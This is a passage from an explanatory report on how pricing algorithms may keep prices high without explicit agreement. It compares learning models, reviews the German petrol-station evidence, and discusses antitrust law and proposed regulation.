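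Cho and Williams explain the episodes with large-deviation theory, which covers how probable rare events are and how they are most likely to happen. After a small disturbance, prices return on average to the Nash price, so only an unusual run of shocks can start an episode. The most likely escape leads towards the joint-profit price because a joint price rise strengthens the belief that caused it. Smaller shocks make escapes easier because they give the firms less of the independent variation they need to detect their mistake. The time between episodes grows exponentially as the firms give less weight to each new observation.

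Of the pricing models, this one is the closest to stochastic collusion in its use of chance, because in both a lucky run of matching moves takes the players away from a state they normally return to. Mutual cooperation then keeps rewarding Bush-Mosteller learners, whereas high prices in this model gradually remove the evidence that led the firms to charge them.

The simulated firms also give each new observation a constant weight of 0.01, so they gradually forget old data. If they weighted all past periods equally, their prices would converge to the Nash price. Constant learning steps also allow slow Bush-Mosteller learners to escape eventually.

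These models have led researchers to disagree about what counts as collusion. Calvano and colleagues count only high prices sustained by rewards and punishments. Banchio and Mantegazza want to include any scheme that gives firms an incentive to keep prices above the competitive level, even if nobody intended it. Cho and Williams keep the narrower definition and conclude that simultaneous price rises do not prove collusion without other evidence, such as the algorithm itself. The definition affects which remedies would help. Preventing programs from using rivals' prices would make retaliation harder, but it would not stop spontaneous coupling or identical bandits from keeping prices high, because those algorithms never receive rivals' prices.

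### Firms that keep up with the average

*Keeping up with the Joneses* (Dixon, 2000) is older than any of these and contains the economic model most similar to Macy's. It describes an economy with a very large number of separate markets, each with two firms. To survive in the long run, firms have to earn at least the average profit in the economy, because investors may otherwise replace the managers or take the firm over. Dixon therefore uses average profit as the firms' aspiration level. A firm that earns at least this much repeats its last choice, while one that earns less experiments, with some minimum chance of choosing each of its options.

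Suppose each market is a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0, and both firms cooperate in a tenth of the markets and defect in the rest. Average profit is then 1.2. The cooperating firms earn 3, which is above average, so they keep cooperating. The defecting firms earn 1, which is below average, so they experiment. When an experimenting pair happens to cooperate, it stops experimenting, and the average rises. Dixon proved that the share of cooperating markets approaches 1 in such an economy, provided that some markets cooperate at some point. If every firm defects from the start, all earn the average and none has reason to change.

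Rising aspirations destroyed cooperation in Macy and Flache's simulations with habituation, but they help it in Dixon's, for two reasons. First, a Bush-Mosteller learner becomes more certain of its choice only when its payoff exceeds its aspiration level, whereas Dixon's firms keep their choice unless their payoff falls below that level. A cooperating firm that earns 3 therefore keeps cooperating even when the average has risen to 3. Second, Dixon's firms cannot get used to mutual defection, because the success of other markets keeps their aspiration level above 1.

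Dixon also reports a simulation of Cournot markets in which two firms each chose among 21 levels of output, with all possible pairs of outputs equally common at the start. Average profit eventually reached 0.125 per firm, the most that both could earn together, but it dropped sharply several times on the way. These drops came when the average rose above what a large group of markets was earning, which made all the firms in that group start experimenting at once. Progress was slow because two firms experimenting at random had only a 1 in 441 chance per round of finding the best pair of outputs.

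The result depends on several assumptions that real industries may not meet:

- If one firm in each market has higher costs, it earns less than the average even when every market colludes, so it keeps experimenting. Dixon could restore widespread collusion in an example by letting less efficient firms accept a lower profit.
- If exploiting a cooperator pays so well that T + S is more than 2R, average profit can rise above R and make cooperation disappointing. With the payoffs 6, 2, 1 and 0 and random experiments, only an eighth of the markets cooperate at any time.
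- If disappointed firms always switch to the best reply, they defect and never discover cooperation. Even a small chance of choosing something else removes this problem.

### How these models compare with stochastic collusion

Banchio and Mantegazza note that the aspiration models of Karandikar and colleagues and of Bendor and colleagues contain a scheme similar to spontaneous coupling. Dixon discusses earlier versions of those models as related work. Cho and Williams mention aspirations only in a footnote, which cites a proof that aspiration learning can make cooperation the only stable outcome of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Neither Dixon nor Cho and Williams cite Macy. The comparison below is therefore based on the learning rules, not on parallels these economists draw.

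| | Stochastic collusion | Spontaneous coupling | Episodes in Cho and Williams's model | Dixon's economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the learner compares | Its payoff with its aspiration level | The stored values of its actions | The profits it predicts from different prices | Its profit with the economy's average |
| How both players reach cooperation | A lucky run of matching moves | Both lose by defecting and switch back together | A lucky run of matching price shocks | One coincidence while both experiment |
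| Why they continue | Both are satisfied | Their values for defection are too low | Each believes the other will follow its price | Both are satisfied |
| How long it lasts | Forever, if nobody makes errors | Until random moves reveal that defection pays | Until the prices stop moving together | Forever |

The most important difference is that a coupled Q-learner keeps prices high because it has an inaccurate value for defecting, while a Bush-Mosteller learner does so because it is satisfied with its profit. An accurate value would make the Q-learner defect at once, ending spontaneous coupling, but would not affect stochastic collusion, because a satisfied Bush-Mosteller learner does not use such information. Most commercial pricing software tries to maximize profit and does not stop at a profit that is good enough, so stochastic collusion in Macy's strict sense is probably rare among such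 programs.

A Bush-Mosteller learner stops trying defection because cooperation has succeeded. Programs with a preset schedule stop exploring whatever their results, so they can get stuck in competition as well as in cooperation. A coupled Q-learner that makes a constant share of its moves at random never stops exploring, so its cooperation keeps breaking down.

The forced-deviation test can distinguish these high prices from ones sustained by retaliation, but only if the researcher first switches off learning. A memoryless program whose values are fixed keeps charging the same price after its rival cuts. If the program is still learning, the cut could start a price war like the one between firms A and B. The researcher would then see the program lower its price for a few rounds and return to the old one, and could easily mistake this for punishment.

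## Evidence from real markets

A researcher can freeze a simulated program and force it to cut its price, but outsiders cannot do this to software that sets prices for real firms. They have to work from the prices customers see, and firms rarely announce when they start using such software. In the main study to get round this problem, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) found that German petrol stations' margins rose by more than a third in two-station markets where both stations seemed to have adopted pricing software. This is good evidence that such software can weaken competition, but the finding has several possible explanations, and at least one fits better than stochastic collusion.

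### How the study identified pricing software

German petrol stations must report every price change to a public register within a minute. Assad and colleagues used these reports for 16,027 stations from January 2016 to December 2018. Trade publications suggested that pricing software became widely available in 2017, but no list of users existed. The researchers therefore looked for sudden breaks in three measures: how often a station changed its price in a day, the average size of the change, and how quickly it reacted to a rival. They counted a station as an adopter if its clearest breaks in at least two of these measures fell within four weeks of each other. About 30 per cent of stations qualified, and most of the breaks came in mid-2017.

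Stations that adopted the software already differed from the others, for example by facing more competitors, so comparing the two groups directly could mislead. Assad and colleagues instead predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's other stations that had adopted. A brand's head office can subsidise the software, and its decision should not depend on conditions at one station. This method would fail if brands made other changes to their pricing policy at the same time.

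The average adopter's margin rose by 0.8 cents per litre, or about 9 per cent. Average margins did not change significantly at stations with no competitor in their postcode. In postcodes with two stations, margins did not change significantly if only one adopted, but rose by 3.2 cents, or 38 per cent, if both did. If the software had only predicted demand or wholesale costs better, it should have helped stations without competitors too, so the increase probably came from weaker competition.

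The size of the effect is uncertain. Of nearly 1,300 two-station markets, only about 100 had two adopters, and the study's margin of error covers increases from about 10 to 66 per cent. The estimate also varies between versions of the study. An earlier version, which Assad released the same year, put the increase at 28 per cent. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, summarise a later version that used four habits, including reactions to oil prices and local weather, to classify about 20 per cent of stations as adopters. It found an increase of almost 40 per cent where all the stations in a small market adopted. The published article, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), reports the same pattern for markets with two and three stations.

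### How long the change took

The table shows the 2020 estimates for two-station markets after both stations adopted. The last two columns give changes in percentage points.

| Time since both adopted | Margin, cents per litre | Chance of matching a rival's cut within five minutes | Chance that the usually dearer station undercuts the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 months | +0.6 (not significant) | +6 | −3 (not significant) |
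| 7–12 months | +1.2 (not significant) | +8 | −6 |
| Over 12 months | +3.9 | +23 | −21 |

Assad and colleagues argue that programs that simply failed to compete would have raised margins at once. They take the delay of about a year as a sign that the programs learned to collude tacitly, as in the simulations by Calvano and colleagues. But the estimates are too imprecise to establish a delay, because a constant increase of 1 cent from the first month would be within the margin of error for all three periods. Even a real delay would not show that retaliation was the cause, because stochastic collusion also takes time.

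How stations responded to price cuts is stronger evidence of retaliation. They became quicker to follow a rival's cuts, which makes undercutting less profitable, but no quicker to follow its increases. The method may have produced part of this result, since a faster reaction to rivals was one of the three habits used to identify adopters. But that would not explain why stations reacted faster only to cuts, and margins still rose when the researchers identified adopters without this habit. The undercutting figures are less reliable. Where neither station had adopted, the more expensive station undercut the other on about 10 per cent of days, so a fall of 21 percentage points cannot be literally true.

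### Other field data

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (October 2026) calls the evidence that algorithmic pricing raises real prices "substantial". It cites field studies including the German one and Musolff (2022), who found price changes on Amazon that were consistent with tacit collusion. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) is more cautious, describing the threat from self-learning algorithms in other markets as still disputed. In American apartment rentals, Calder-Wang and Kim (2024) found signs of both harm and benefit to competition. None of these studies observed the internal workings of two learning programs.

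Data from online shops suggest that high prices can arise without collusion. MacKay and Brown found that of five large online retailers, two could change prices only once a week, one daily, and two within the hour. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, used a model to show that simple algorithms reacting to rivals can raise prices even when firms compete. As *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022) explains, a slow firm gains little by cutting its price if a faster rival will undercut it at once. The slow firm therefore keeps its price above the competitive level, and the faster firm charges slightly less.

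The German data do not fit this account well. If speed alone raised prices, margins should have increased when only one of two stations adopted the software, and they did not.

### What prices leave out

In Germany, nobody outside the firms knows which algorithms the stations used. A trade magazine reported in December 2017 that software from the Danish company a2i Systems had been available there since the summer, and Harrington (2024) describes it as widely adopted in Germany, but the company told Assad and colleagues that it had never operated there. The company's published description of the software lists competitors' prices among the inputs but does not mention Q-learning or deliberate experiments, so even this program may not learn as the simulated ones do.

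The quick matching of price cuts suggests that the German software used rivals' prices. Macy's learners do not see those prices, and they could rarely detect a rival's cut within five minutes from a change in their own profit. Chance could still have determined which pairs of stations reached high prices. In that case, margins would have jumped at different times in different markets, and in some they would not have risen at all. The estimates above average over these markets, so they would look much the same whether margins rose gradually in every market or jumped in a growing number of them.

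The next table sets out what investigators would expect to find under each explanation if they had access to the programs.

| Explanation | Does the program use rivals' prices? | Rival's reaction to a forced cut, with learning switched off | Further evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned retaliation | Yes | Lowers its price | Cuts lose money because of the reaction |
| Stochastic collusion | No | None | The program stops trying other prices once its profit meets a target |
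| Spontaneous coupling | No | None | The program's estimate for the low price is out of date |
| Faster reactions without collusion | Yes | A faster rival undercuts at once | Firms can change prices at different speeds |
| Shared supplier | Possibly | Depends on the program | One client's data affect another client's prices |

To fill in such a table for a real market, investigators would need several kinds of records:

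- the code and settings of each version, including its inputs, its memory and any profit target
- every recommended and charged price with its time, marked to show random trials and human overrides
- the program's stored values or probabilities before and after each update
- contracts with suppliers and records of how they use each client's data
- the results of forced price cuts and price rises

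Records from a single market would not show the role of chance, because each pair of pricing programs has only one history. Investigators could rerun the same two programs many times from the same starting point with different random draws. If some runs settled on high prices and others on low ones, the difference would be due to chance.

### Why the law looks for an agreement

High prices alone do not violate the rules against collusion. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American statute, forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers agreements, decisions by associations of firms, and concerted practices, in which firms knowingly cooperate without a full agreement. Green and colleagues cite a distinction American lawyers make between tacit agreement, which Section 1 can cover, and mere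 tacit coordination, which it cannot. These lawyers call the line between the two indistinct.

Clark and Ershov conclude that a firm that adopts pricing software unilaterally would not violate the competition statutes of most jurisdictions. By that standard, learners that coordinate by chance are well within the law, since each owner may have installed one without considering what the other would do.

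### Cases about shared software

The best-known American cases concern alleged coordination through shared software, rather than algorithms that learn to cooperate by chance. In its suit against RealPage, the Justice Department alleged that landlords coordinated rents through software that pooled competitors' nonpublic data, as *Learning to Charge More* (2025) recounts. The department has since settled with the company. Plaintiffs in such cases often allege a "hub-and-spoke" conspiracy, in which the supplier is the hub and its customers are the spokes. They must also show a rim, which is an agreement among the customers.

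Two federal appeals courts have ruled on casino hotels' use of pricing software supplied by Cendyn. In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025), the Ninth Circuit held that competing Las Vegas hotels' independent purchase of licences for the same software did not by itself give their guests a Section 1 claim. The Supreme Court declined to review that decision on 20 April 2026.

On 29 July 2026 the Third Circuit allowed a similar case about Atlantic City hotels, *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment*, to proceed. According to *Third Circuit Revives Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Claims Against Casino Hotels*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, the judges were persuaded by allegations that the hotels continuously gave Cendyn nonpublic data on prices and occupancy, accepted about 90 per cent of its recommendations, and raised room rates while occupancy fell. These allegations are unproven, since the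 court decided only that the claim was plausible enough to continue. Willkie's *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims Against Casino Hotels* (2026) describes an arguable split between the Third and Ninth Circuits. However, the Las Vegas plaintiffs had dropped their hub-and-spoke claim, so the Ninth Circuit never ruled on it.

The Third Circuit looked for parallel conduct together with "plus factors" that suggest an agreement. One of these was conduct against a firm's own interest, such as keeping prices high when a cut would bring in more customers. Independent learners could show both parallel conduct and this plus factor, because a satisfied Bush-Mosteller learner also passes up the gain from undercutting. An investigator who saw only the prices might wrongly suspect a conspiracy. Independent learners would not exchange nonpublic data, so evidence of such an exchange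 is one of the most useful things to check for.

### What current rules would reach

American enforcement agencies have taken a broader view than the Ninth Circuit. According to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Implications of Algorithmic Pricing* (2025), the agencies argued that competitors can violate Section 1 by using a common algorithm for their starting prices, even if their final prices differ, and that signing up with a common supplier can amount to accepting an invitation to act together. Legislators have also concentrated on shared software and data. California restricts common pricing algorithms, and New York restricts using algorithms to set residential rents. The Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act, a federal bill introduced in 2024, defines pricing algorithms broadly but focuses on those that use competitors' nonpublic data.

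Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government, considered the problem in 2018 and asked for more evidence. According to Clark and Ershov, it suggested that the law might later require firms to prove that their algorithms had not contributed to an infringement, or might extend liability under Article 101 to software suppliers.

| Rule or proposal | What it targets | Would it reach separate learners that share no data? |
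|---|---|---|
| Sherman Act, Section 1 | Agreements | No |
| Article 101 | Agreements and concerted practices | No, unless the firms knowingly cooperate |
| US agencies' position | Joint use of a common algorithm | No |
| California's restrictions | Common pricing algorithms | Probably not |
| Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act (bill) | Use of competitors' nonpublic data | Probably not |
| German proposal on suppliers | Suppliers' part in collusion | Only if the law first counts the result as collusion |

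The case is harder when two firms buy identical programs that learn separately, like the bandits Douglas and colleagues simulated. The agencies' argument about common suppliers might cover these firms, but under the Ninth Circuit's ruling their independent purchases would not be enough for liability.

Testing algorithms before firms use them, which Clark and Ershov also suggest, would catch learned retaliation but could miss stochastic collusion and spontaneous coupling.

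MacKay and Weinstein (2022) propose regulating when and how firms set prices, which would not require proof of collusion. A limit on how often prices may change, for example, would also apply to independent learners. It would delay stochastic collusion but not prevent it. The 250 rounds that Macy and Flache gave their fast learners would take about ten days at one round an hour, and more than eight months at one round a day.
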